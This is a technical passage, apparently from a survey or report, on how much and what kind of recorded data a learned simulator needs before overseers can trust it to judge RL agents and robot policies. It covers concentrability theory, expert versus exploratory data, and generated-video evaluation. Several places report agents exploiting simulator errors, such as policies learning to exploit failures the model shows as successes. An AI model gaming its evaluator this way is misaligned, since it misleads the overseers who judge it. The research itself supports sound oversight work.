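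Xie and colleagues prove that adding camera images doesn't raise coverability if each image could have come from only one underlying state, even though a robot hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. They prove the same for a background that changes independently of the agent, such as traffic outside a window. A robot whose camera shows which square it is on still has coverability of at most 30. But a simulator trained on its images has to learn which parts of them matter, and coverability doesn't measure how hard that is.

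It also doesn't determine how much data a learner needs. Li (2025) proves in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that, for some problems with constant coverability, the number of samples needed to find the best policy in a given class grows exponentially with the horizon. The learner there makes no assumption about how the environment works, so it has little basis for applying what it saw in one state to another.

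### Guarantees for one good policy and for every policy

When the aim is to find one good policy, as in most offline reinforcement learning, the data need to cover only the policy the learner is meant to match. This condition is called single-policy concentrability. Expert data are ideal by this standard because the expert's concentrability coefficient is 1.

The usual method is to be pessimistic about whatever the data don't cover. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) take all the candidate simulators that fit the records about equally well, judge each policy by its worst result in any of them, and choose the policy whose worst result is best. With enough data, the chosen policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. The amount by which it can fall short is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of records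 and C is larger when the data cover the comparison policy less well. If C is four times as large, the same guarantee requires four times as many records.

Even so, the simulator may not be able to evaluate an arbitrary policy. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, illustrate this with slot machines. A model can be right about the best machine and wrong about the payouts of all the others. Someone who only wants to play the best machine would never notice, but an overseer is usually more interested in the others.

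Overseers need a guarantee that covers the agents they will judge. If they will judge only one agent, its own C is enough, and the simulation lemma applies however good or bad the agent is. If they don't yet know which agents they will judge, the data must cover every policy in the class those agents might come from, a condition called all-policy concentrability. Dann and colleagues prove that if no policy in the class visits any pair more than a fixed multiple of its frequency in the data, the simulator's error in each policy's value is bounded by that multiple times a measure of the simulator's error on the data. They add that the guarantee fails if the data don't cover the states an adversary would visit.

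The result is about the value of a policy under a given reward. An overseer can apply it to safety by setting the reward to 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. If they use the task reward instead, the guarantee doesn't cover falls.

Uehara and Sun's argument relies partly on the fact that, if the true environment is among the candidate simulators, a policy's worst result across them is never better than its real result, even if the data don't cover that policy. An overseer could use this too, by approving an agent only if its predicted failure rate is acceptable in every candidate simulator that fits the records. Poor coverage would not make this test unsafe, but the overseer would reject many good agents, because some candidate would predict disaster in situations missing from the records. In practice, it is hard to search all the simulators that fit the records, and testing only a handful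 gives weaker assurance.

### Counting disagreements instead of visits

The ordinary C counts every unvisited pair as completely unknown, even though an engineer who has seen a robot step forward on squares 1 to 4 has some idea of what will happen on square 6. Uehara and Sun account for this with a model-based concentrability coefficient. For each candidate simulator, they average the squared one-step error over the target's behaviour and divide it by the average over the data. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. They show that it never exceeds the ordinary C.

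Suppose the engineers know the layout of the platform, including the drop. Their only unknown is the chance that a forward step slips, which they correctly assume is the same on every square. On the dry platform that chance is zero, so a candidate that puts it at 0.1 is wrong by 0.1 on every forward step. The expert steps forward 4 times in a 12-step attempt, and the forward-marching robot does so 10 times before it falls. The coefficient is therefore 10/4, or 2.5, even though the ordinary C is infinite. Expert records are now good enough, because the slip chance on the four squares they cover is also the slip chance on the other six.

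If the engineers aren't sure about the drop, one candidate might have a barrier at the end of the platform. It would predict every expert record perfectly but get the forward step from square 10 wrong, so the coefficient would be infinite again. Only records from near the edge could rule out that candidate.

The most dangerous case is when the engineers wrongly assume that the floor continues beyond square 10. Every candidate simulator then predicts that the robot will keep walking. Calculated on this assumption, the coefficient is 3, because the robot would step forward 12 times instead of 10. The guarantee doesn't apply, even though the coefficient is reassuringly low, because the true environment isn't among the candidates.

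Similar measures exist for other kinds of structure. If the effects of actions depend linearly on a set of features, the data only have to cover the combinations of features that matter to the target. This measure can be finite even when the ordinary C is infinite. If the state consists of separate parts that follow their own rules, covering each part can be enough, but we would need to test whether a trained simulator generalises to new combinations of parts.

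In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) relax the requirement further. They use the records to assign a probability to each candidate simulator, then average the errors over the candidates before taking the ratio. They call the result Bayesian concentrability and prove that it never exceeds the largest ratio among the individual candidates.

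In the paper's example, one candidate is slightly wrong everywhere, and another is perfect on the data but wrong about something the target does. The second candidate makes the ordinary model-based coefficient infinite, but the Bayesian coefficient stays finite because the first candidate's errors on the data keep the average above zero. A finite value is reasonable for an agent that wants to do well on average over its beliefs. It is less reassuring for an overseer, because the second candidate may be the one that matters and the records can't rule it out.

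Ni and colleagues use the measure to show when an agent that averages over simulators will outperform a pessimistic one. They illustrate this with two slot machines, only one of which appears in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays that machine. The averaging agent briefly tries the other one and keeps playing it if it pays better. If the untried machine could injure someone, an overseer would want to avoid even that brief trial.

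| Measure | What has to be covered | What the guarantee supports |
|---|---|---|
| C for the best policy | Everything the best policy does | Learning a policy about as good as that one |
| C for the agent under review | Everything that agent does | Judging that agent |
| All-policy concentrability | Everything any policy in a class does | Judging any agent in the class |
| Coverability | Nothing yet, since it describes the best data that could exist | Planning data collection, and some guarantees for agents that explore |
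| Model-based concentrability | Differences between candidate simulators that affect one policy | Learning a good policy in Uehara and Sun's theorem, and judging an agent if calculated for that agent |
| Bayesian concentrability | The same differences, averaged over plausible simulators | Learning a policy that does well in the true environment |

### How far to trust the calculation

The formula H × C × error gives a worst case, in which all of the simulator's errors fall on the pair where the target's behaviour differs most from the data and all push the prediction in the same direction. Real errors are usually more spread out. But a simulator tends to be least accurate where it has the fewest records, and the ratio is also high there, so an overseer shouldn't assume that the bound is far too pessimistic.

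In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Michael Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's records and tested it, without retraining, on increasingly different policies. The model's error rose as the difference grew, but more slowly when the model had more training data. More records of the same policy therefore reduced error on somewhat different policies too. The ordinary C can't capture this benefit because C depends only on proportions.

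The measurement accompanied a version of the simulation lemma that splits the possible error into two terms. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes these as the model's bias and the divergence between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. Janner and colleagues responded by starting short simulated rollouts from recorded states, and short rollouts became standard. Ni and colleagues report that most methods still use between 1 and 20 steps, while theirs routinely uses 64 to 512. It can do so partly because it stops a rollout when several simulators' predictions of the next step differ too much. These results concern task scores and average prediction error, and a model could do well on both but still miss a rare hazard.

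Calculating C is also difficult because it seems to require knowing where the agent will go, which the simulator was supposed to predict. Dann and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since good coverage requires data from the very policies that might exploit the simulator. For a single agent, the simulation lemma can avoid this problem. Its argument also works if the imagined rollout starts in the simulator and finishes in the real environment, and the bound then depends on where the agent goes in the simulator. An overseer can run the agent there, count the pairs it visits and compare them with the records.

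This check works for the forward-marching robot even with the simulator trained only on expert records. The simulated robot reaches square 5 and steps forward, and no record contains that step. That makes C infinite whatever the simulator predicts next, so the overseer knows not to rely on the rest of the rollout.

With camera images, there are no repeated states to count, so the ratio has to be estimated. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating coverage before deploying a policy learned from fixed records, and not deploying it if coverage is poor. Until more data arrive, he prefers giving a range of possible values for the policy to trying to improve it. However, an estimated ratio is least reliable where records are scarce, so a low estimate is weaker evidence than a low count.

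The assumption that the true environment is among the candidate simulators is harder to check. Steier writes that learning from fixed records without this assumption remains poorly understood, because errors from the wrong kind of model, too few records and poor coverage all interact. The simulation lemma holds without this assumption. It requires only the real one-step error on the data, which the overseer can estimate from fresh records, at least where outcomes are simple enough to compare. But if the model can't represent the environment, more data may never reduce that error enough.

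The model's errors then depend on how its developers trained it. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator with limited capacity that is trained to predict everything may distort the parts that matter to fit the static. They propose training simulators to predict the value of policies instead, so that the simulator can leave out the static. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But if the developers define value by the task reward, such a simulator may also leave out a hazard that doesn't affect the reward. An overseer who asks about that hazard would need a simulator trained to model it.

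## Choosing between expert, random and intermediate data

If an overseer doesn't know how a new agent will behave, the coverage calculation favours a mix of sources. Experiments with trained simulators generally support this, but most measured how well an agent performed a task after learning from the records. Only a few checked the simulator's predictions about other agents, which are what an overseer needs.

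### From labels to measurements

The labels in D4RL (Fu et al., 2020) gave researchers a common way to compare datasets, but datasets with different labels, such as "medium" and "replay", differ in several ways at once. Replay data come from less skilled policies than expert data and also include more kinds of behaviour, so either could explain a gap in results.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) described the choice as a trade-off between quality and coverage. An agent needs examples of good actions, but to improve on the recorded policy, it also needs examples of actions that policy would normally avoid. A random policy tries every action, but only in the states it reaches. A fixed rule always takes the same action in a given state, so its records don't show what any other action would have done there.

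A year later, *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaced the labels with two measurements: trajectory quality, based on the returns in the records, and state-action coverage, based on how many different state-action pairs they contain. The researchers measured both for 150 datasets and trained several kinds of agent on each dataset. Agents that copied the recorded behaviour did better as quality rose. Variants of DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, needed high coverage. Algorithms that keep the new policy close to the recorded one did well if either measure was high or both were moderate. Replay data had a good balance of quality and coverage.

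None of these agents used a learned simulator. The coverage measure also counts every pair equally, which is a weakness for oversight. On the ten-square platform, a hundred robots that never go past the dock can fill up to fifteen pairs, while one robot that marches off the edge fills only ten. The first dataset can score higher even though only the second covers another robot that marches off the edge.

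*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) makes a similar point about factory scheduling, where coverage mattered more than quality. It attributes this to two features that many other tasks lack: the reward matches the objective exactly, and every simple scheduling rule takes the same number of steps. Neither coverage nor quality shows whether the records contain enough examples around the states that a good policy visits.

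In 2022, Yarats and colleagues released ExORL, a collection of exploratory data. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* that ExORL showed ordinary algorithms can do well offline if the data are exploratory enough. They add that it only compared exploratory data with task-specific data and did not examine which properties of the data made the difference. Later experiments have varied those properties more deliberately, and several trained simulators.

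### Expert records alone

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared data sources on 31 tasks in about 2,000 training runs. Eighteen tasks involved simulated bodies such as a four-legged robot, eight involved a robot arm, and five were small arcade games, with camera and sensor versions of the same task counted separately. Every agent used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a simulator from records and trains its policy entirely on rollouts inside that simulator.

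The team trained three versions of the agent:

- The Active agent collected its own records as it learned, for a million steps.
- The Passive agent had all of the Active agent's records from the start but could not add to them.
- The Tandem agent saw the same batches of records as the Active agent, in the same order. It differed only in its random initial weights.

Every 5,000 steps, the team ran each agent for four attempts in the real environment. They recorded its score and its simulator's loss, which combines errors in predicting observations, rewards, internal states and the end of an attempt.

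The Passive and Tandem agents scored lower on many tasks, and their simulators had higher loss. In one task, only the Active agent got a ball from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner. The median place on its final route appeared 650 times in the records, compared with about 55 times for the Passive agent's route and 37 for the Tandem agent's. At one point, the Passive agent's simulator showed the ball near the goal when the ball was in an unfamiliar part of the maze.

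Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to missing feedback. If the Active agent's simulator wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the agent goes there and the new records correct the error. A Passive agent can learn to exploit the same error, but no new records arrive to correct it.

The Tandem agent had the same design, task and training data as the recorded agent, so it was about as similar as a new agent could be. It still reached states that the records hardly covered. An overseer therefore can't assume that a retrained copy of a familiar agent will stay within the states covered by the original's records.

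However, the scores don't measure how inaccurate the simulators were. In another experiment, the team gave the Tandem agent an exact copy of the Active agent's simulator at every training step. The Tandem agent's performance still dropped, slightly in a hopping task but substantially in one with a four-legged robot. Some of the loss therefore came from how the policy learned rather than from the simulator.

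Chen and colleagues compared expert data with other data by splitting the Active agent's records in half. They called the first 500,000 steps suboptimal and the second 500,000 expert, then sampled 500,000 steps from the whole to make a mixed set. Because the three sets were the same size, the amount of data could not explain any differences in their results.

Passive agents trained on the expert half did worst, and their simulators' loss was high and kept growing during training. The mixed set generally beat the suboptimal one, so expert records were useful as part of a mix. The exception was the camera version of the maze, which the Active agent had solved by the halfway point. The second half mostly repeated the same route, so mixing it in displaced more varied records from the first half.

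The "expert" half of the data in this experiment came from an agent that was still learning, so it may well have been more varied than demonstrations by a fully trained agent. The problem could be worse with real demonstrations.

One reason is that a simulator can fit expert records while ignoring actions, as in the platform example. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this problem in a simulated robot-arm task in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*. A simulator trained on 3,000 demonstrations, plus 500 episodes chosen to show effects of actions that the demonstrations lacked, followed commands to the gripper about as faithfully as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. More expert data helped, but reaching a similar result took about 85 times as much data.

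### Random and exploratory records

Chen and colleagues also had the Active agent collect records by exploring with Plan2Explore, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where several predictive models disagree. A separate policy learned the task from those records but did not collect any.

The Passive agents now generally did better than the Active agents, and on some tasks they matched an agent that had collected its own task-oriented data. The Tandem agents mostly did about as well as the Active ones, so broad data had largely made up for the missing feedback.

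Pure exploration failed on harder tasks, though. Agents trained on exploratory data did much worse than agents trained on task-oriented data at making a four-legged robot run using camera images, and at picking up and placing an object. Chen and colleagues explain that many of the exploratory records were irrelevant to the task and interfered with learning the policy. On another task, which rewarded the agent only at the goal, the records probably contained too few rewards to learn from.

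An overseer would want to know whether the simulator was also at fault. A curiosity-driven four-legged robot might spend most of its million steps rolling around and very few running. Its simulator might then predict running inaccurately, which would matter a great deal to someone judging a robot that runs. Or the simulator might predict running accurately while the policy never learns to run, which would matter much less.

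The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the team measured each simulator's loss on its own agent's behaviour, so a simulator whose agent never learned to run was never tested on running. Chen and colleagues did find that simulators trained on exploratory data could have low loss even when their agents scored badly, because the data also covered regions far from the usual route to the goal.

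Combining the task reward with the exploration reward worked better on the hard tasks. The team gave the agent that collected the data a weighted sum of the two, with weights adding up to one. In the three tasks they examined in detail, the best exploration weight was 0.5 for the running robot and 0.9 for the maze and for picking and placing. These weights apply to the reward, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the records showed exploration.

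Sobal and colleagues tested random behaviour in a simpler setting. In their Two-Rooms environment, a dot has 200 steps to go through a door and reach a random location in the other room. They compared PLDM, a method that learns a simulator and uses it to plan, with five model-free methods, which learn to act without predicting what the environment will do. PLDM's simulator predicts a compressed description of the next image rather than the image itself.

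In the good-quality records, the dot kept moving in roughly the same direction. In the random records, it picked a new direction at every step and mostly jittered around its starting point. The largest distance between two points on a path averaged about 28 units in the good records and 10 in the random ones, in an environment 64 units wide.

As the share of good records fell to zero, PLDM and a model-free method called HILP held up best. HILP learns a map in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them. With entirely random records, PLDM clearly beat the other four model-free methods but not HILP. Sobal and colleagues suggest that those four performed poorly because they trained on pairs of nearby states, so distant goals fell outside their training data. A simulator only has to learn what each action does, which it can do from short, aimless paths.

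But every recording started at a random location, which gave the random data good coverage that random actions alone would not have produced. On our platform, a robot that starts at the wall and acts at random falls in about one attempt in 4,500. If it started on a random square instead, it would fall on its first step in one attempt in 30. Both datasets would be labelled "random", but only the second would be much use for learning about the edge. Being able to reset the agent anywhere may therefore matter more than whether its actions are random.

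### Intermediate policies

The most direct evidence about intermediate policies comes from *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026), which trained robot policies to imitate human demonstrations and saved checkpoints (copies of a policy at different stages of training). With more training, the policies became more reliable in situations they could already handle but often lost the ability to succeed in harder ones.

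An average success rate can hide this change. Suppose an early policy succeeds half the time from each of two starting positions, while a later one always succeeds from the first and never from the second. Both average 50 percent. Given ten attempts from each position, the early policy will almost certainly succeed at least once from both, while the later one will succeed only from the first. Sun and colleagues call the chance of at least one success in k attempts "pass@k", and they use it with a large k to measure how broad a policy's abilities are.

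They then tested whether a broader policy produces better data for a simulator. For each of two simulated robot-arm tasks, tidying up a mug and threading, they made two training sets. Both contained the same 200 demonstrations, but one added 1,000 rollouts from an earlier, broader checkpoint and the other added 1,000 from the final checkpoint. The two checkpoints had similar average success rates. They kept the failed rollouts because failures also show what actions do.

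The simulators received two compressed camera frames and predicted the next three states without further observations. Sun and colleagues tested both simulators on the same held-out episodes, which came from checkpoints across the whole training run. The simulator trained with the earlier checkpoint's rollouts had lower error at all three steps on both tasks.

| Task | Error two steps ahead, with earlier checkpoint's rollouts | Error two steps ahead, with final checkpoint's rollouts | Reduction |
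|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | 0.1033 | 0.1059 | 2.5 percent |
| Mug tidying | 0.1275 | 0.1291 | 1.2 percent |

These differences are small compared with the effect of predicting further ahead. With the final checkpoint's rollouts, error on the mug task rose from 0.1003 at one step to 0.1291 at two and 0.1484 at three.

The difference was larger on a physical robot that pushed a T-shaped block. The team combined the human demonstrations with 200 rollouts from either epoch 46 or epoch 200, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They tested the simulators on 100 rollouts from five checkpoints between those two, none of which had supplied training data. Using rollouts from epoch 46 rather than epoch 200 improved image accuracy by 1.1 decibels, which is roughly a fifth less squared error per pixel. The advantage was the same for the first four predicted frames and the next four,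 which the simulator had to predict from its own earlier output.

This design is unusually useful for our question because it kept the amount of data fixed and, in the simulated tasks, kept average success roughly fixed too. The result therefore probably reflects the variety of the behaviour. At least on the physical robot, the simulator was also tested on policies that had not supplied the rollouts.

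However, all the test policies came from the same training run and had learned from the same demonstrations. The result is therefore better evidence about new versions of a familiar agent than about an agent built elsewhere. The measure was average prediction error, which could fall without the simulator getting better at predicting rare failures.

The experiment also doesn't suggest collecting data from incompetent policies. On the physical robot, the earlier checkpoint succeeded more often than the final one, by 10 percentage points on single attempts. Sun and colleagues chose it by sampling many actions for each situation in a held-out set of demonstrations and comparing them with what the person had done. If the best samples are close to the person's action, the policy can still find a good action, and if most samples are close, it is reliable. They picked the checkpoint that best balanced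 these two criteria, without having to run any of the policies. In one run of the threading task, this was epoch 350 of 800.

An overseer who has only a fully trained expert can create intermediate behaviour by adding noise. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) did this in three tasks where several agents have to coordinate. At each step, each agent acted at random with probability σ and otherwise followed the expert. Ghosh then tested the simulators on policies that behaved differently from the expert, including random and adversarial ones.

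More noise led to lower error, and under adversarial policies the error fell by up to a factor of 100. Ghosh also derives a theoretical limit on the error that is proportional to 1/√σ, where σ is the share of random actions. Raising that share from 1 percent to 4 percent halves the limit, as does raising it from 20 percent to 80 percent. Each added percentage point of noise therefore lowers the limit most when the data contains little noise.

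Random actions are especially useful in data from several agents because the agents' actions tend to be correlated. Two cars waiting at a traffic light both move when it turns green, so a simulator might learn that one car moves because the other does. If the cars sometimes act at random, the simulator can learn from the records what each car's action does by itself.

Ghosh pooled results from 1,240 trained models to see whether a better estimate of the causal structure also helped. Models with better estimates predicted more accurately, but this association disappeared once Ghosh accounted for the amount of noise. A model without causal structure did about as well when trained on the same data, although the structure helped when agents saw only part of the environment or the layout changed. At least in the simpler cases, then, the choice of data mattered more than whether the model had a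 causal structure.

Too much noise can reduce coverage in a longer task, because an agent that acts mostly at random may never reach the states that matter. In the tree of choices, for example, the noisy expert gave better coverage than random data for agents that deviated from the expert's path up to four times.

### Adding the new agent's own records

Chen and colleagues also let the Passive agent collect some records of its own. At regular intervals, it ran its current policy for 2,000 steps in the real environment and added the results to the training data. They set the intervals so that this data came to 1, 10 or 50 percent.

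With 10 percent, the Passive agent generally performed as well as the Active one, and its simulator's loss fell considerably. With 1 percent, results on some tasks fluctuated widely and were sometimes worse than with no new data. Chen and colleagues suggest that so little data may have disturbed training without being enough to correct the agent's mistakes.

They then made the process adaptive. After every 5,000 steps, they divided the simulator's loss on the agent's latest behaviour by its loss on the stored records. If the ratio was above 1.35, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. This achieved similar performance with an average of 5.67 percent self-generated data, though the share ranged widely, from none on two tasks to 20 percent on a camera-based reaching task. The average also excludes the four real attempts needed for each check, so it understates the agent's time in the real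 environment.

An overseer can do the equivalent by running the agent under review for a short time under supervision and adding those records to the data. If they make up a tenth of the data, the agent's concentrability coefficient is at most 10. This works only if the agent does not change afterwards and the overseer can run it safely. If even a short run could cause serious harm, the overseer would have to use records of a similar but safer agent instead.

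The loss ratio can also be falsely reassuring. In a game where the agent crosses a busy road, being hit by a car sends it back to the start. Chen and colleagues found low simulator loss in this game despite poor performance, and suggest that the agent returned to familiar states before errors could build up. Similarly, the forward-marching robot on the platform takes nine ordinary steps before the one that goes over the edge, so a simulator that misses the fall would still predict nine of the ten steps correctly.

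### Separating amount, diversity and quality

Sobal and colleagues varied the amount of data and its coverage separately, which makes the comparison unusually clear. With 3 million steps of good-quality data, PLDM reached the goal in 97.8 percent of attempts. With only a few thousand steps, it still succeeded in nearly 80 percent and did better than all the model-free methods.

They then went back to 3 million steps but removed every path that went through the door, as about 35 percent normally did. PLDM's success rate fell to 34.4 percent, so a few thousand well-spread steps were more useful to it than 3 million with none through the door. HILP still succeeded every time, and the other four methods succeeded between 8 and 26 percent of the time. A simulator is therefore not always the best way to use incomplete records, but an overseer can't just switch to HILP, because HILP learns how to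 reach goals and doesn't predict what another agent's actions will do.

The length of each recording affected PLDM much less. Sobal and colleagues kept the total at 3 million steps but cut the recordings from 91 steps to as few as 16, although the longest journey took about 90. PLDM and HILP could join short pieces together, and the other methods mostly could not. The result was similar for a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal about 200 steps away, with PLDM and HILP succeeding every time, even with short recordings. An overseer with many short, overlapping recordings may therefore not need to replace them with long ones.

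Variety in surroundings differs from variety in behaviour. In another test, Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on a million steps spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, then tested them in new mazes. PLDM did best, even when trained on only five mazes. The way of acting was the same throughout, so the test measured how well the methods handled new environments, but not how well the simulator would handle a new agent.

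Most of the other comparisons changed more than one property of the data:

| Comparison | What the researchers varied | What else changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, split records | Stage of training | Skill and variety together | Task score, and loss on the agent's own behaviour |
| Chen and colleagues, exploration reward | Weight on exploration | Skill, variety and the number of useful rewards | Task score, and loss on the agent's own behaviour |
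| Chen and colleagues, self-generated data | Share of the agent's own records | Total amount of data | Task score, and loss on the agent's own behaviour |
| Sobal and colleagues, random data | Share of random paths | Skill and distance travelled | Task score |
| Sobal and colleagues, no door | Coverage of one place | Little else | Task score |
| Sun and colleagues | Checkpoint that supplied the rollouts | Little else in simulation, but also skill on the physical robot | Prediction error on a range of checkpoints |
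| Ghosh | Share of random actions | Skill and the states that agents reached | Prediction error under other policies |

Quality is the hardest property to interpret. A simulator can learn as much about what an action does from a failed attempt as from a successful one, so a high return isn't useful in itself. But skill affects which states an agent can reach. Recording what happens when a robot drops a cube from a height, for example, requires a policy that can lift the cube. Expert data are valuable to an overseer mainly because they include states like this, but they rarely include anything going wrong there.

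The right-hand column of the table is the main reason for caution. As in the slot-machine example, a simulator can help one agent score well and still be wrong about everything that agent avoided, including actions another agent may take.

Frequent replanning also hides errors, as it did with the racing car that Kazantzidis and colleagues tested. PLDM normally received a new image and replanned after every step. It kept 90 percent of its original success rate when it replanned every 16 steps, but only 62 percent when it replanned every 32 steps.

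The results also depend on the type of simulator. Sobal and colleagues adapted DreamerV3 to plan similarly to PLDM and trained it on the same good-quality data. The adapted DreamerV3 succeeded in only 24 percent of attempts, compared with 97.4 percent for PLDM in the same test. So a data mix that works with one design may not be enough for another.

### A starting mix

The studies don't agree on a single best mix, but together they support including several kinds of data. If an overseer can collect new records and knows little about the agents to come, a reasonable place to start would be:

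| Share of recorded steps | Source | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | Skilled agents from several training runs | States that only a competent agent can reach |
| 30 percent | Earlier checkpoints, and skilled agents with different amounts of noise | Mistakes and recoveries near those states |
| 30 percent | Exploratory or random behaviour from many starting points | Actions that competent agents rarely take |
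| 10 percent | Supervised runs of the agent under review, or of the most similar agent that is safe to run | Situations that the other records miss |

No study has tested this mix. The equal shares limit the harm from misjudging which of the first three sources matters most, because a new agent that behaves exactly like one of them has a concentrability coefficient of at most about 3.3. The final 10 percent follows Chen and colleagues' result. It is best to collect that part last, when the agent is available and the overseer can see where the other records are sparse.

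An overseer who knows more about the agents or their task should adjust the share of each kind of data. Someone who only has to judge small updates to a familiar agent could use more data from checkpoints and less from random behaviour. If the agents might behave adversarially, exploratory data and noise should make up a larger share. For a robot that must be skilled to get into danger, such as one that lifts heavy objects, random behaviour will add little unless it starts from states that a skilled agent has reached.

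The experiments give reasons not to treat any of these percentages as a rule. The best weight on exploration was 0.5 for one of Chen and colleagues' tasks and 0.9 for two others, and their adaptive method added anywhere from no self-generated data to a fifth. Bateman and colleagues found that the most efficient way to collect data depended on which kind of behaviour they tested the simulator on. They also found that most ways of collecting data stopped improving the simulator long before it was accurate enough, so adding more data in the same proportions may not help.

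The overseer also can't tell from a percentage how many useful records there will be. The platform's specification requires about 5,000 records of some pairings, and one of the most important is a forward step from square 9 to square 10. A robot that walks to a randomly chosen square and then acts at random takes that step in roughly one attempt in 30, so collecting 5,000 examples requires about 150,000 attempts. A robot that starts at the wall and acts at random takes it in only about one attempt in 800, so it would need about 4 million attempts.

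Suppose the robot that walks to random squares supplies 30 percent of all attempts. A dataset of 10,000 attempts would then contain about 100 examples of the step, which is far too few, while a dataset of 500,000 would contain the full 5,000. The overseer should therefore work out how many records each important situation needs before choosing the shares that will supply them.

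## Setting the mix for robots and for software agents

Developers already use learned simulators to judge both robots that handle objects and language models that operate computers. The same starting mix won't suit both, because the agents make different mistakes and their simulators start out able to predict different things.

### Judging a robot in generated video

A robot's simulator is often an action-conditioned video model. It takes recent camera images and the robot's next few movements, and generates the images the cameras would record. To evaluate a policy, the overseer gives the model one real image of the scene and lets the policy respond to generated images from then on. A person or another AI model then watches the video and decides whether the robot did the task. The share of successes over many videos is the policy's predicted success rate.

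Developers have mostly trained these models on human demonstrations, which nearly always succeed. In these demonstrations, whenever a gripper closes beside a carrot and rises, the carrot rises too. A video model can learn that pattern without learning that the fingers have to touch the carrot. If a poor policy closes its gripper two centimetres to the left, the model may show the carrot in the gripper anyway. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, call this "hallucinated success" and found it was the most common error in models trained on human-collected data. The policy sees the generated image, so it carries on as if it were holding the carrot, and its later actions look just like those in a successful demonstration.

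A model that turns failures into successes overrates bad policies most. Suppose it does this to 30 percent of failures and gets every real success right. A policy that succeeds in 90 percent of attempts would have a predicted rate of 93 percent, while one that succeeds in 10 percent would have a predicted rate of 37 percent. The ranking is still correct, but it could be reversed if the error rate differed between policies. If the model turned 40 percent of failures into successes for a policy that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, its predicted rate would be 43 percent, higher than that of the policy that succeeds in 10 percent.

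### Letting the robot play

Yin and colleagues had a robot arm collect its own data. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, used an image of the table to propose an instruction, such as pushing an object forward. A second model, which turns images and instructions into movements, tried to carry it out. The first model varied its verbs and object descriptions because small changes in wording made the arm behave very differently. If an object drifted towards the edge of the arm's reach, the first model issued an instruction to bring it back. The system could run unsupervised for up to eight hours.

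The team collected 30 hours of this play with a bowl and small objects, with blocks, and with a towel. For comparison, people operated the same arm remotely, either to demonstrate tasks or to play freely with the objects. Every video model started from the same pretrained checkpoint. The team tested the models on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies and grouped the clips by what happened in them. The numbers below measure how different the predicted images look from the real ones, so lower is better.

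| What happened | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Human play, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

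With six hours of each, training on robot play instead of demonstrations reduced the error by 2 percent on successful clips, about 18 percent on missed grasps and 14 percent on collisions. Using five times as much play reduced the error by another 13 percent on successful clips and 3 percent on missed grasps, but slightly increased it on collisions. For every kind of failure, switching from demonstrations to play helped more than collecting five times as much play. Yin and colleagues also found that adding more human data brought only marginal gains, while the play-trained model's overall image quality kept improving up to 30 hours of play.

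They then used the models to judge 18 policies trained on demonstrations of varying quantity and quality. Each policy made 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones. The play-trained model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. All the play came from one policy following many different instructions, so the training data did not need to include many policies to be useful for judging many.

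The model trained on human play predicted missed grasps better than the model trained on demonstrations, but it was the worst at judging policies, and its images were often blurry. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can hurt if it doesn't resemble what the policies do. An overseer therefore shouldn't choose a data mix only by how well the resulting model predicts recorded clips.

The team also trained policies inside the models. Training in the play-trained model raised success rates on the real robot by up to 65 percent. In the model trained on demonstrations, policies learned to exploit failures that the model simulated as successes, and their success rates on the real robot fell.

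### Making failures on purpose

Robot play produces failures by chance, but Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) produced them deliberately in *ProWorld*. They started with a successful grasp recorded in a conventional physics simulator, restored the scene, and replayed the movements with the arm shifted slightly to one side before the gripper closed. The simulator then computed what happened to the object. They kept a replay as a missed grasp only if the object rose by less than a set threshold of at most 5 centimetres.

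This is a form of intermediate data, in which an expert's movement contains an error at the moment it matters most. These failures made up 10 percent of the records the team used to adapt the video model to a particular robot and its tasks. The other 90 percent came from the real robot.

The team tested three policies on four tasks, which gave 12 pairs of real and predicted success rates. They fitted a line to these pairs, with x as the real rate in percent and y as the predicted one, so a perfect simulator would give y = x. The line was y = 0.76x + 18.41 without the failure data and y = 0.82x + 10.53 with it.

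| Real success rate | Predicted without failure data | Predicted with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 18 percent | 11 percent |
| 25 percent | 37 percent | 31 percent |
| 50 percent | 56 percent | 52 percent |
| 75 percent | 75 percent | 72 percent |
| 100 percent | 94 percent | 93 percent |

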